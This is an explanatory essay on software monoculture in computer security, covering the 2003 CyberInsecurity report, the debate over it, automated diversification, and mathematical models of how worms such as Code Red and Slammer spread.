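# Software monoculture and artificial diversity as a security defence

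## How one flaw can affect many computers

A software monoculture is a population of computers in which most machines run the same software and so share its flaws. The word comes from farming, where it means growing a single crop. Security specialists began to dispute the idea after *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) used the term to criticise the dominance of Microsoft's products.

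Critics of monoculture propose diversity, so that computers doing the same job do not all have the same flaws. Some diversity already exists because companies sell competing products. Engineers can also create it deliberately by automatically generating programs that behave the same for users but differ internally. This is called artificial diversity, or automated diversification. How much protection diversity gives depends on the kinds of flaws and how attackers use them.

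### Faults, failures and attacks

Engineers who build reliable systems distinguish a fault, which is a mistake in the program, from a failure, which is a wrong result when the program runs. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) describe a step between the two in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. The fault first produces an error, meaning a wrong value inside the system, and a failure follows only if the error reaches the service that users receive. Many errors never get that far, for instance because the program overwrites the bad value before using it.

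A fault can also lie dormant until a particular input activates it. For example, a billing program that mishandles 29 February works correctly on every other day, even though the fault is always in the code.

The same fault can cause an accidental failure if that input turns up in ordinary use, or allow an attack if somebody works out which input activates the fault and sends it on purpose. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers both possibilities: one of its definitions of *vulnerability* is a weakness that an actor or event may "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger". Avižienis and colleagues classify the typical software vulnerability as an honest mistake that the programmer didn't notice, even if someone later exploits it maliciously.

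A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use, and in software it is usually a fault. A misspelt menu label, for example, is a fault but not a vulnerability, because an attacker can't use it. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to make software do what an attacker wants.

### Worms and patches

An attacker can aim an exploit at one machine by hand or build it into a program that spreads on its own. *Explore Terms*, the glossary of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines a worm as a self-replicating, self-contained program that uses networks to spread itself. A virus attaches itself to another program. Each machine that a worm infects can attack others without anyone having to click on anything. The first famous worm, the Morris worm of 1988, infected an estimated 6,000 systems on the early internet, according to IEEE's *Computer worms*,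 and led directly to the founding of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Uniform software greatly helps a worm spread, because a worm can enter only machines on which its exploits work.

The usual response to a vulnerability is a patch, a change to installed software that corrects the flaw. An organisation can also put the vulnerable machine behind a firewall, switch off the affected feature or uninstall the program. But only a patch or a newer version of the software removes the vulnerability completely while keeping all the program's functions (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022, *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*).

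Souppaya and Scarfone give several reasons why patches often come late. A vulnerability may be announced days, weeks or months before the patch is released. The vendor may have stopped supporting the product and will never release one. When a patch is available, an organisation may need to test it first or wait for a scheduled outage. The risk usually rises during the delay, because public knowledge of a flaw makes attackers more likely to write exploits for it. Attackers sometimes find a flaw before defenders know of it, which makes a zero-day attack possible. Until they are patched, all copies of the program share the same flaw.

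### A picture of memory corruption

Much of the research on artificial diversity concerns attacks that exploit a programming mistake to change the contents of the target program's memory. The buffer overflow is the easiest of these attacks to picture.

Suppose a program reads a name into a buffer, a fixed space in memory with room for 20 characters. Near the buffer, the program stores a return address, which is the location of the instruction it will run after it has dealt with the name. If 60 characters arrive and neither the programmer's code nor the programming language checks the length, the program copies all 60. The first 20 fill the buffer, and the rest spill into the neighbouring memory and overwrite the return address. When the program has finished with the name, it reads part of the input as the return address and jumps to the location it specifies.

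If someone accidentally types too much, the overwritten address probably points nowhere useful and the program crashes. An attacker chooses the input so that the address points to code that does what the attacker wants.

Buffer overflows are an old and common mistake. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert*, issued with the FBI in 2025, lists their possible consequences as corrupted data, exposure of sensitive data, crashes and unauthorised code execution. The two agencies call them "unforgivable defects" because manufacturers have long had effective ways to prevent them. The most thorough is to use a programming language that manages memory safely. But CISA acknowledges that rewriting existing programs in such languages takes significant effort, which helps explain why the flaws persist.

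The attacker's need to know the program's internal layout is important to the case against monoculture. The new address must land in the right spot and lead to code that is actually there, and both depend on that layout, which users never see. *SoK*, a survey of automated diversification by Larsen, Homescu and colleagues (2014), treats this dependence as the basis of the whole defence. Attackers often rely on predicting details such as the memory locations of sensitive objects, and removing that predictability can do about as much good as restricting what attackers may do with it. If anything, attackers now depend on the layout more than before. They used to supply their own code along with the input, but after operating systems began refusing to run data as code, many turned to code-reuse attacks, which string together pieces of code already in the target program.

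Suppose the code an attacker wants to run is at address 5,000 in one copy of a program and at address 7,312 in another. An input that sends the first copy to address 5,000 sends the second there too, but the second has something else at that address and most likely crashes. Its owner loses the service for a while, but the attacker does not gain control of the machine and would need to prepare a different input to do so.

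### Why identical copies matter

Software companies normally give every customer the same copy of a program, so what an attacker learns from one copy applies to the others. Larsen and colleagues describe how an attacker downloads the program that the victims use, probes it privately for a vulnerability, turns the vulnerability into an exploit, and can then target every system that runs the program. Because the attacker does the hardest part of the work only once, uniformity gives attackers economies of scale, as it does software makers.

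Real computers are no longer quite so uniform, because many systems load a program at a randomly chosen place in memory. *Security through Diversity* (Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz, 2014) calls this "a poor man's diversity". It moves every address in a block of memory by the same amount, so an attacker who learns one address can work out the others.

If three or four combinations of software account for 90 per cent of machines, then three or four exploits, one for each combination, put 90 per cent of machines at risk. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) calls this the small-exploit principle. The number of exploits needed for broad coverage depends on how many dominant products there are, and hardly at all on how many flaws each contains, because one usable flaw per product is enough. If ten products each accounted for 9 per cent of machines, the same coverage would take ten exploits, provided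 that no two products shared a flaw.

The number of machines "at risk" is an upper limit, because it counts every machine with the flaw, including some that will be switched off, patched, or out of the attacker's reach. The 90 per cent figure is also an assumption, though it broadly resembles the real market. *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* (2025) describes how a few pieces of software dominate most of the machines at the network's edge, even though the internet runs on open standards that anyone may implement. A vulnerability in one of these programs exposes millions of hosts at once.

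Identical copies also help defenders, because a vendor can write one patch and send it to everyone. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz, who favour diversification, acknowledge that current update systems depend on the monoculture and that a single patch could not repair copies that all differ internally.

### What the potato comparison asserts

Critics of software monoculture nearly always mention a crop disease. At the launch of the 2003 report, its authors cited the Irish potato famine of the 1840s and the boll weevil's destruction of the cotton industry, according to the news story *Potatoes, Cotton, and Cyber Insecurity*. Bruce Schneier, one of those authors, told the potato story again in 2010 in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. In his account, the Irish planted a single variety, and one rot, *Phytophthora infestans*, destroyed the genetically identical plants. He contrasted them with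 South American farmers, who traditionally grew many varieties, each suited to its own soil and climate.

The analogy is based on shared susceptibility. When the members of a population share the trait that a disease or exploit depends on, whatever can harm one of them can harm them all. Two biologists made the same point in a 2002 letter to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, quoted in ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004). They wrote that computer infection, like the biological kind, spreads according to how susceptible the population is. The comparison does not establish that every susceptible machine will be infected, or how quickly, and it does not show that diversity is worth its drawbacks. A PBS account of the famine, which also draws the parallel with Microsoft's software, acknowledges that planting a single crop yields more food, even though it makes the fields hospitable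 to pests and disease.

Schneier himself thinks the comparison with potatoes is imperfect. Two computers with the same operating system can have different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and patches, whereas genetically identical potatoes have no such differences. He cites the Storm worm, which by his figures reached between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or less than 1 per cent. People can also develop and distribute patches during an outbreak, a response that a field of potatoes lacks. He also objects that the South American crop consisted of hundreds of varieties, while an organisation that diversifies its computers might manage only two operating systems, which he considers little better than one.

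These are good objections to treating the famine as a forecast, but they do not refute the claim of shared susceptibility. The Storm worm's potential victims did have a weakness in common, and some other difference or a timely defence saved most of them. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against using the farming analogy as a substitute for argument. They examine the objections to employers all using the same hiring algorithm one at a time, and find several of them weaker than the critics supposed. The crop analogy needs the same scrutiny in computer security, where it can suggest a hypothesis but cannot establish how large the danger is.

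### Three kinds of diversity

Proposals to reduce the weaknesses that computers share differ in what they vary. In *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, Baudry and Monperrus (2014) survey research on all of these approaches, from 1970s work on fault tolerance to security research in the 2000s, and remark that the research communities involved do not necessarily know one another.

**Product diversity** is the use of different existing products, across a population or within one organisation. A company might run half its web servers on Apache and the other half on Microsoft's competing product. Baudry and Monperrus call this natural diversity, because competition produces it without anyone planning it. Their examples include browsers, operating systems, firewalls and databases. The buyer needs no access to the source code and no new research, only the staff and money to look after more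 than one product. The number of available products limits this diversity, and so do common standards, because programs that exchange web pages or PDF files must follow the same rules.

**Design diversity** is the deliberate development of several programs for the same task by separate developers. An organisation might give three teams the same written requirements for a firewall and tell them to work independently. Each team's program is called a version. The three versions run side by side, and the majority decides where they disagree. The teams may use different algorithms or programming languages, but they work from the same specification, so a mistake in it can pass into all three versions. This approach also requires writing the program three times.

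**Automated diversification** varies a program's internals without requiring a different product or different programmers. A tool, often a compiler (which turns a programmer's text into instructions a processor can run), makes random choices that do not affect what the program does. It might reorder instructions or insert some that do nothing, which shifts the position of everything after them. Each resulting program is called a variant, and it has the same intended behaviour as the original but different internals. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz imagine an app store where two people download the same app and notice no difference between their copies, but the code is at different addresses in each. An exploit built for one copy would then probably fail on the other.

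This approach addresses Schneier's complaint about numbers, because a machine can produce as many variants as there are customers. But every variant reproduces the original program's behaviour, including its programmers' mistakes. If they forgot to require a password before displaying a private record, every variant will display the record without one. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz acknowledge that diversification does not affect attacks that rely on defective program logic, because it preserves the program's meaning. Separately written versions could differ in this respect if at least one team remembered to require the password.

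## The 2003 argument against one dominant operating system

Geer and colleagues published *CyberInsecurity* on 24 September 2003, after a summer of damaging worms. They cited an estimate by mi2g, a London security firm, that malicious software had done up to $107 billion of damage worldwide that year, nearly $30 billion of it through the SoBig worm. Those numbers look high compared with a Lawfare article's best estimate of just over $250 billion, in 2025 dollars, for worm damage over the whole period from 1999 to 2004.

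The lead author, Dan Geer, was chief technology officer of @stake, a security consultancy. The publisher was the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had campaigned against Microsoft for years. Two years later, in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, Geer wrote that the authors had "invented nothing" and had only put the case together in one place. He thought the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word "monoculture" about computers, at a 1997 workshop on operating systems. A January 2002 paper by John Quarterman, later one of the seven authors, compared the internet with the cotton economy that the boll weevil ruined. Dash (2006) quotes it in *Monoculture Considered Harmful*, which has the same title.

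Their argument comes down to five premises:

1. Nearly all computers run the same software and so share its flaws.
2. An attack on one of these computers can spread by itself to others like it, in a cascade.
3. Spare machines of the same kind do not stop a cascade, but machines of different kinds do.
4. Microsoft's products are unusually complex and hard to leave, which makes the danger worse.
5. The market will not correct this, so governments have to.

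Only the fourth premise depends on facts specific to Microsoft. Geer told a reporter that a monoculture of Linux, the free operating system, "would be just as bad" (Olavsrud, 2003, *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*).

### 1. Nearly all machines share the same flaws

The 2003 argument used market share as evidence that most computers had the same flaws. The research firm IDC reported that Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and OneStat.com, another firm, put its worldwide share above 97 per cent. These figures support the claim that most people used Windows. That their computers had the same flaws is an inference, because people ran different releases of Windows with different patches and settings.

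Marcus Ranum, a firewall designer, attacked that step in an essay that most defenders of uniformity later quoted. *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (Geer, 2004) reproduces the main passage. Ranum argued that his computer was not "just Windows", because its security also depended on patches, firewall rules, browser settings and antivirus software. He would accept the word "monoculture" only if every system had the same software, security policy and patch level, which he was sure would never happen. Ranum (2005) still called the whole concept "ridiculous" in *MJR on Linux/OSS*, a mailing-list post.

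Geer replied that Ranum had confused monoculture with cloning. Machines in a monoculture do not have to be identical. The proportion that share a vulnerability only has to pass some critical threshold, which people may recognise only after crossing it. This is a fair answer, since a difference between two computers protects one of them only if it interferes with the particular attack. But it also means that sales figures are not enough to establish whether a monoculture exists in Geer's sense. That requires finding out how many machines a given exploit would work on.

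The best-known figure on that question is from Schneier, who wrote in 2010 that the Storm worm had reached less than 1 per cent of computers. He credited Ranum with pointing out the differences that protected the rest. The figure is rough, because Schneier gives no source for it and his count ranges from 1 to 10 million machines. It also covers only the machines that Storm infected, which may be far fewer than a better worm could have reached. Even so, it counts against the 2003 paper's claim that most of the world's computers were vulnerable to the same viruses and worms "at the same time". On the other hand, a million captured computers are enough for an attacker to do serious harm.

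Some industry analysts thought the paper had identified the wrong cause. Michael Gartenberg of Jupiter Research argued that any popular operating system attracts virus writers, and that "monoculture has nothing to do with it". He recalled that viruses regularly plagued Macintosh users in the early 1990s, when Apple had a double-digit share of the market. Popularity may explain why attackers choose Windows, but one attack then works on so many computers because they share the same flaws. If four systems each had a quarter of the market, attackers might well target all four, but each exploit would reach at most a quarter of the machines. The Macintosh example shows that less common systems are not immune, but the paper had not claimed they were.

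Critics also asked why the paper singled out operating systems. Every computer on the internet uses the same communication protocol, TCP, so they argued that TCP should be a dangerous monoculture too. Geer answered that a protocol is only a set of rules, and that monocultures arise among the programs that implement it. His example was a series of attacks on machines using SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. ASN.1, the notation used in SNMP messages, was so complicated that hardly anyone wrote software to process it, and nearly everyone relied on one ASN.1 compiler. In 2010 Schneier distinguished less sharply between protocols and their implementations. He counted a vulnerability in a protocol among the things that could expose everyone, and accepted that being on the internet requires some uniformity.

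### 2. Attacks cascade between machines of the same kind

Geer and colleagues thought that an attack on computers could threaten a whole society either by hitting something unique and indispensable, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, or by spreading uncontrollably from machine to machine. A country can protect a few unique systems by concentrating money and experts on them, but it cannot do that for millions of home and office computers whose owners know little about security. Those computers were also the fastest growing in number.

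The paper's examples of cascades were Nimda and Slammer, two worms that attacked Windows computers. Nimda could get in through any of five vulnerabilities. Slammer used a flaw for which a patch had been available for six months. According to the paper, both worms spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers".

They also argued that the danger was growing quickly. The number of networked computers was rising by an estimated 50 per cent a year, and the computing power that a given sum could buy was doubling every 18 months. If attackers could always hijack the same fraction of machines, the computing power they controlled would double every ten months. This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption of a constant fraction, for which they offered no evidence. Their figures are also slightly inconsistent, because they give the same growth as a factor of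 2.7 a year, which would mean doubling in just over eight months.

Two years later Geer tried to work out what cascades meant for a single company. Suppose that each of its *y* computers has a probability *x* of catching an infection over some period, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them catches it is then

1 − (1 − *x*)^*y*.

By Geer's formula, a company with 5,000 computers has an even chance of at least one infection when each computer's risk is about 1 in 7,200. For 100,000 computers, a risk of 1 in 144,000 each is enough. Geer concluded that at those levels of risk, the whole company has an even chance of going down. That follows only if the first infection spreads to every other computer in the company, an assumption he stated openly. The formula gives the chance that a cascade starts, and diversity might not lower that chance. If half the computers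 ran a different system, an infection could still get in, but one that worked on only one of the systems could reach only half the company.

Another sum in the same article is wrong. Geer took a report that attackers were capturing 30,000 computers a day, assumed that each stayed captured for 100 days, and estimated that attackers controlled perhaps 15 per cent of the world's 200 million PCs. But 30,000 a day for 100 days is 3 million machines, or 1.5 per cent. The following year, eWeek (2006) still attributed an estimate of more than 15 per cent to him.

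Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, made the most damaging objection to the claim about cascades when he debated Geer in June 2004 at the annual conference of USENIX, an association of computer systems engineers and researchers. According to eWeek, Charney pointed out that Slammer had infected "a tiny fraction of 1 percent" of the machines on the internet, yet its traffic measurably slowed the network. He said that splitting the world between two operating systems would therefore be useless, and that it would take millions of operating systems to make a difference. According to notes by an attendee, cdevers (2004), in *USENIX '04*, a Google engineer in the audience described a similar problem, in which one attack launched from Windows machines could swamp Google's Unix servers and use up their bandwidth.

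Slammer was therefore a poor illustration of the claim that nearly all computers have the same vulnerabilities. Charney's point also shows that owning a different system does not protect anyone from the traffic that infected machines produce, and *CyberInsecurity* had already acknowledged that non-Microsoft systems suffer too. Diversity can still prevent a worm from taking over a machine, even if traffic from infected machines floods it. Estimates of how many machines a worm would take over at different levels of uniformity depend on the model of its spread. Geer cited research that found risk rising sharply once a single platform reached 43 per cent.

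### 3. Only machines of different kinds stop a cascade

Engineers usually guard against breakdowns with spares. A hospital has a backup generator because the mains and the generator are unlikely to fail at the same time. The 2003 paper accepts that spares work well against random faults. But a spare computer with the same vulnerability falls to the same attack, so having more of them "cannot help if an attack can reach them all". The paper instead proposes using more than one kind of device and more than one brand of operating system.

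The critics doubted that any affordable amount of diversity would protect against worms better than identical spares, though none of them defended identical spares as a protection. Charney argued that in a world divided equally between Windows and Linux, an attacker could write one program that attacked both, or launch two attacks at once. Nimda, which had five ways into a system, shows that worm writers were already combining exploits. In *Heterogeneity as a Form of Obscurity*, a mailing-list post from the month before the report, Cowan (2003) estimated that an intelligent attacker needs about twice the effort to defeat two different systems as to defeat one, and that running both also costs the defender about twice as much. If that is right, product diversity gives the defender no net advantage. Schneier's low opinion of having just two systems is consistent with this estimate, and he also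 worried that a mixed network may be only as secure as its weakest part.

Perry Metzger, another of the seven authors, replied to Charney from the floor of the 2004 debate. According to cdevers's notes, Metzger agreed that diversity would not fix everything but said it helps with certain classes of problem. He asked whether Charney would really assert that using only Windows machines makes anything safer from worms. Charney answered that old, unpatched copies of Windows were bad and that customers should work out where diversity would help them most. This partly conceded Metzger's point, and Charney did not claim that uniformity itself protected anyone against worms.

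Geer also replied that diversity would raise the skill an attacker needs. In a uniform population, an amateur who knows one target well can find it everywhere, and Geer thought the resulting flood of amateur attacks helped professionals go unnoticed. Doubling the effort would not stop a government's hackers, but it might discourage many amateurs. He also argued that diversity need not be limited to a handful of products. He suggested using some of the growing power of computers to give every machine a different instruction set, the basic commands its processor executes. This automated diversification would be very different from buying a second brand of operating system. Charney thought that what Geer wanted was 50 to 100 years away.

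The two sides also argued about biology. In Geer and Aucsmith (2003), *Monoculture*, a pair of short articles in a security magazine, Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft pointed out that living things standardise too. Their defences vary, but they share much of their basic chemistry, including the Krebs cycle, by which cells release energy from food. Aucsmith said computers also combine varied defences with standard interfaces. In the 2004 debate, Geer responded that the genes behind this shared chemistry are "the most protected we have". By that standard, a universal operating system would be acceptable only if its defences were exceptionally good, and nobody was claiming that about Windows in 2003.

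Geer then overreached by proposing to treat the rule that nature's lessons apply to computing as the null hypothesis, which would stand until somebody disproved it. Vividness is not a good reason to assume that an analogy holds. Jim Hurley, an analyst at Aberdeen Group, told the E-Commerce Times that the biological model was "a crock of garbage", and instead blamed badly designed access controls in all kinds of products. The argument about spares follows directly from the fact that identical machines have identical flaws, so it does not depend on the biology.

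### 4. Complexity and lock-in make the danger worse

*CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* accused Microsoft of deliberately tying its products together. Windows, Internet Explorer and Office communicated through complicated, undocumented interfaces, so customers could not easily replace one of them with a competitor's product. This kept people on Windows, and the paper argued that it also weakened security, because programmers take more care over a component that must communicate with unfamiliar software than over one that expects to "speak only to friends".

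They then tried to estimate how much worse Microsoft's software was. Their figures for this and for market share vary a good deal in quality:

| Figure | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Windows was 94% of US consumer client software sold in 2002 | IDC | Measured, but counts sales and not machines in use |
| Windows had over 97% of the world market | OneStat.com | Estimated |
| Windows NT's code grew by 35% a year | Microsoft's own figures | Measured |
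| Microsoft's operating systems had 4 to 6 times as much code as competitors' | "Consensus estimates", with no source named | Estimated |
| They had 15 to 35 times the complexity-based quality costs | The square of 4 to 6, rounded | Inferred |
| They had 15 to 35 times as many flaws | The assumption that flaws increase in step with complexity | Inferred |

The authors based the last number on a rule of thumb, not a count of flaws. The rule is that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, so they squared 4 and 6 to get 16 and 36, and made the result their "default assumption" about flaws. If flaws instead increased in proportion to code, Microsoft's systems would have only 4 to 6 times as many as their competitors. The authors also applied the rule inconsistently. They said that Internet Explorer's code grew by 220 per cent a year, implying that its complexity grew by 380 per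 cent. But growth of 220 per cent multiplies the code by 3.2, and squaring that gives an increase of more than 900 per cent. Their answer is correct only if the code grew *to* 220 per cent of its earlier size.

According to a count that Gartenberg cited, 16 of the 29 security advisories that the CERT Coordination Center issued in 2002 involved Linux or other open-source products. That is hard to reconcile with a ratio of 15 to 1, let alone 35 to 1. Advisories are a crude measure, though, because one advisory may cover several flaws and "open source" includes many separate programs.

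Charney agreed with the general principle, telling the USENIX audience that complexity is the enemy of security. But complexity affects how many flaws a product has, and the case against monoculture requires only one flaw that is present nearly everywhere. A simple, well-written operating system on 94 per cent of computers would still expose all of them at once when somebody found an exploitable flaw. The rest of the argument would therefore mostly hold even if the factor of 15 to 35 were wrong.

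Microsoft had issued 39 patches in 2003 by 16 September, about one every six days, and the authors doubted that many users could keep up. Some organisations delayed patches for testing, because fixing one flaw in a complicated system can introduce another. The patching argument soon weakened. In 2006 John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told eWeek that Microsoft's better security, predictable updates and patch-management tools had made it "much cheaper to deal with a single platform".

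### 5. The market will not correct it

"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" argued that competition could not solve the security problem while customers were unable to leave Microsoft. It called on governments to force Microsoft to publish its interfaces and work with other companies on common specifications. It also proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the machines in government or in a critical industry. It did not recommend splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, because "one would just inherit two monopolies rather than one".

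Aucsmith's main reply was that customers had chosen uniformity for good reasons. Companies standardise their hardware and software to save on buying, running and maintaining it. Many also write their own programs, and would have to redevelop them for each system. He wrote that an airline does not fly as many types of aircraft as possible just to guard against a design defect grounding one of them. Charney made the same comparison in the debate, citing Southwest Airlines, which flew a single type of plane so that any of its pilots could fly any of its planes. Southwest knew that the authorities might ground that type, and accepted the risk.

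ADTmag also raised the question of expertise in January 2004, asking whether anyone believed that the same staff could secure eight web servers and five databases better than one of each. Schneier had come to agree by 2010. He wrote that running half Windows and half Linux would cost less than twice as much as running one system, since some of the skills overlap, but that one system "locked down by experts" is far more secure than two run by people who know each less well. By then he thought the 2003 argument had understated the cost of diversity.

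Geer agreed that diversity was expensive, but argued that uniformity only seemed cheap because companies did not count the labour of patching and cleaning machines, which their system administrators had to keep doing, as a cost of monoculture. Neither he nor Aucsmith put a figure on the cost of diversity or uniformity.

Businesses that worked out the costs mostly agreed with Aucsmith. In *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria?*, O'Grady (2003) reported with some scorn that Gartner was advising organisations in October 2003 to deploy some other platforms as a defence against attacks on Windows. Continental Airlines considered adding other platforms after Slammer disrupted its operations. Its head of information security, Andre Gold, told eWeek in 2006 that the decision "came down to economics", because each additional system would need its own specialists. By then Pescatore was summing up the economics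 as "standardize, standardize, standardize".

These are good reasons for a company to buy one system, but they do not show that the market takes account of the danger. When an airline's only type of plane is grounded, the airline and its passengers bear most of the loss, whereas an infected computer goes on to attack other people's computers. The company that saved money by standardising pays for only part of that damage. Charney partly conceded this at USENIX. According to the attendee's notes, he said that markets "are not designed to deal with these needs", and recalled that when he urged the leading vendors to take security seriously as a prosecutor in the early 1990s, he was told that customers cared far more about features.

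### Geer's dismissal and the publisher's interests

The report appeared on a Wednesday. Geer told reporters on a conference call that morning that he worked for @stake but that the opinions in the report were his own. On Thursday, @stake announced that he no longer worked there and gave his last day as Tuesday, the day before the report came out. In an interview the following week, Geer said he was surprised because he had often expressed similar views in public while working for the company (Fisher, 2003, *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*).

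@stake had Microsoft as a client and had examined some of Microsoft's software designs for security problems. @stake officially stated that it had not sanctioned Geer's part in the report and did not agree with the report's "values and opinions". *More on Dan Geer* (Stormwalker, 2003) reproduces further remarks that @stake staff made to the magazine *Computerworld*. Chris Wysopal, the director of research, said that the company did not dispute the basic premise that diversity is safer, but found the report one-sided. Another official, who would not be named, confirmed that @stake had fired Geer and said the reason was "ethics and respect for clients".

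Both companies denied that Microsoft was involved. Geer thought the truth would be "forever impossible to ascertain", and suggested that a company as powerful as Microsoft would not have needed to make a phone call. The anonymous official's explanation is consistent with that, since it suggests that @stake acted to protect its relationship with a client, which it could have done without being asked. No evidence has emerged that Microsoft made a request.

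The episode had some effect on who was willing to speak. Geer said that he asked nine academics to sign the report and that all of them called it "too hot for their position". Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, who later moderated the USENIX debate, was one of those he approached but gave a different reason. Rubin was an expert witness in a lawsuit against Microsoft and did not think it was a good time to add his name, though he was appalled by the firing. Schneier spoke of "a huge chilling effect" in HeraldNet's *Critic of Microsoft software loses his job* (2003), an Associated Press story.

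The report's publisher, CCIA, was hardly neutral either. Its members included some of Microsoft's biggest rivals, and it had raised the security dangers of monopoly during the American antitrust case against the company. In its introduction to the report, CCIA insisted that the authors had reached their conclusions independently. CCIA and Microsoft ended their dispute in November 2004. Microsoft (2004) announced that it would join the association and compensate it for some of its legal expenses, while CCIA agreed not to take its challenge to the antitrust settlement to the Supreme Court. The Register (2004) put the payment at $19.75 million, of which $9.75 million went personally to CCIA's president, Ed Black. When @stake dismissed the report's lead author, Black had described him as "speaking in the interest of national security".

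CCIA's motives are a reason for caution about the proposed remedies, because Microsoft's competitors would have wanted published interfaces and a version of Office for other systems even if worms had not existed. Those motives do not affect whether two copies of Windows share a flaw.

### Geer's claim of vindication

The report attracted much attention but changed very little about what people bought. Ten days after it appeared, members of the House of Representatives questioned the chief information officer of the Department of Homeland Security about monoculture. Geer noted in 2005 that the department had nevertheless ended up with more than 200,000 desktop computers, all running Microsoft's software. The National Science Foundation gave Forrest and Mike Reiter, of Carnegie Mellon University, $750,000 to study diversity as a defence. Geer later said there had been no great rush to diversify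 since the report.

In March 2006 Microsoft announced that its next operating system, Windows Vista, would load programs at random places in memory (address space layout randomisation). Geer told eWeek that he felt "total vindication". In under three years, he said, the idea had gone from something that could get a person fired to a government research priority and "a product plan at Microsoft".

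He had a point, but "total" overstated it. By randomising the layout, Microsoft accepted that attackers benefit when every copy of a program is the same inside, which supports what Geer had said about shared vulnerability. It did not meet the 2003 report's demand for more than one brand of operating system, and it did nothing about lock-in. eWeek still put Microsoft's share of desktops at 97 per cent. Geer had described this kind of outcome a few months earlier, when writing about Microsoft's purchase of a company that made virtual machines, which can seal off old and insecure software from the rest of a computer. He said that the technique "breaks the monoculture without breaking the monopoly".

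His co-authors interpreted events differently. Quarterman dismissed the idea that Microsoft's improvements had made the internet safer, and pointed to the criminals who now ran large businesses on hijacked computers. Rebecca Bace thought that Microsoft was "coming around". Schneier told eWeek that the danger was greater than in 2003 because Windows had spread to mobile devices and embedded systems. Four years later he still called monoculture dangerous and diversity important, but had decided that protecting the existing infrastructure mattered more.

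In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Geer (2024), in *It Is Time to Act*, responded that there was "nothing new to be said". He repeated that security policy and competition policy are inseparable, and that cascading failures will continue for as long as any technology is allowed to become universal. The outage does extend his original case to accidents. In 2003 he and his co-authors were concerned with attackers, and treated accidents as random faults that spare machines could absorb. The CrowdStrike update crashed many similar machines at once, so a spare running the same software would not have helped.

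Dan Geer put more weight on recovery in an interview after the US election of November 2024, The Cipher Brief's *An Exclusive Chat with Cyber Legend Dan Geer*. He did not know whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, finding and fixing them is worth the money, provided programmers do not add new ones faster. If they are dense, the effort is wasted and gives a false impression of progress. As long as nobody knows which is true, he said, the prudent course is to make repair almost instantaneous and to preserve "uncorrelated operational mechanisms" so that one system's failure does not bring down the next.

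## How far an outbreak spreads in a uniform population

The 2003 argument relied on attacks spreading quickly among similar computers, but Geer and colleagues did not work out how quickly, or how much a mixed population would slow them. Researchers studying real worms already had a simple formula that can be used to calculate both.

### How a scanning worm grows

The simplest kind of worm picks internet addresses at random and sends its exploit to each one. Suppose that every infected machine probes *r* addresses a second, that there are *A* addresses in all, and that *V* of them belong to vulnerable machines. Each probe has a *V*/*A* chance of finding a vulnerable machine, so one infected machine finds *rV*/*A* victims a second on average. The victims then start probing too. The number of infected machines therefore grows exponentially at the rate *rV*/*A*, and it doubles every

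ln 2 ÷ (*rV*/*A*) seconds.

Growth slows once many of the probes reach machines that the worm has already infected. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, wrote *K* for the initial growth rate and *a* for the infected proportion of the vulnerable machines, which gives

d*a*/d*t* = *Ka*(1 − *a*).

The result is an S-shaped curve that ends with every vulnerable machine infected. With a *K* of 1.8 per hour, the curve is a good fit for data on the probes sent by Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. At that rate, the number of infected machines doubled about every 23 minutes at first.

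In this model, halving the number of vulnerable machines makes each doubling of infections take twice as long, but the worm still infects all the machines that remain vulnerable. Code Red is a rough example. It stopped spreading by design on 19 July and revived on 1 August, when its growth rate *K* was only 0.7. Staniford and colleagues concluded that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable machines between those dates. The worm still spread through the remaining 40 per cent or so, doubling about once an hour. The researchers inferred the size of the remaining population from the growth rate, so Code Red does not independently test the formula.

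### Slammer and Witty

Slammer allows a better test, because researchers measured its probes and its victims separately. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) counted 74,856 infected addresses, which they considered a lower bound, and found that each infected machine sent about 4,000 probes a second early on. The internet then had 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) addresses. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, the formula gives a growth rate of 0.070 per second and a doubling time of 9.9 seconds. The paper reported a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, plus or minus 1. A vulnerable population of about 88,000 would remove the difference, and that number is within the range of 75,000 to 100,000 victims that Shannon and Moore (2004) later gave in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*.

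However, the reported doubling time may be too long. Moore and colleagues also estimated that each infected machine initially compromised about 7 others a minute, and treated this as equivalent to doubling every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one machine takes about 8.6 seconds (60 divided by 7) to infect one other, but new victims start infecting machines during that time, so the infected population doubles in about 5.9 seconds. A curve in the journal version, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), has a similar rate of 6.7 a minute. The formula predicts only 4.2 a minute for 75,000 machines, which is the right order of magnitude but may underestimate Slammer's speed by about 40 per cent.

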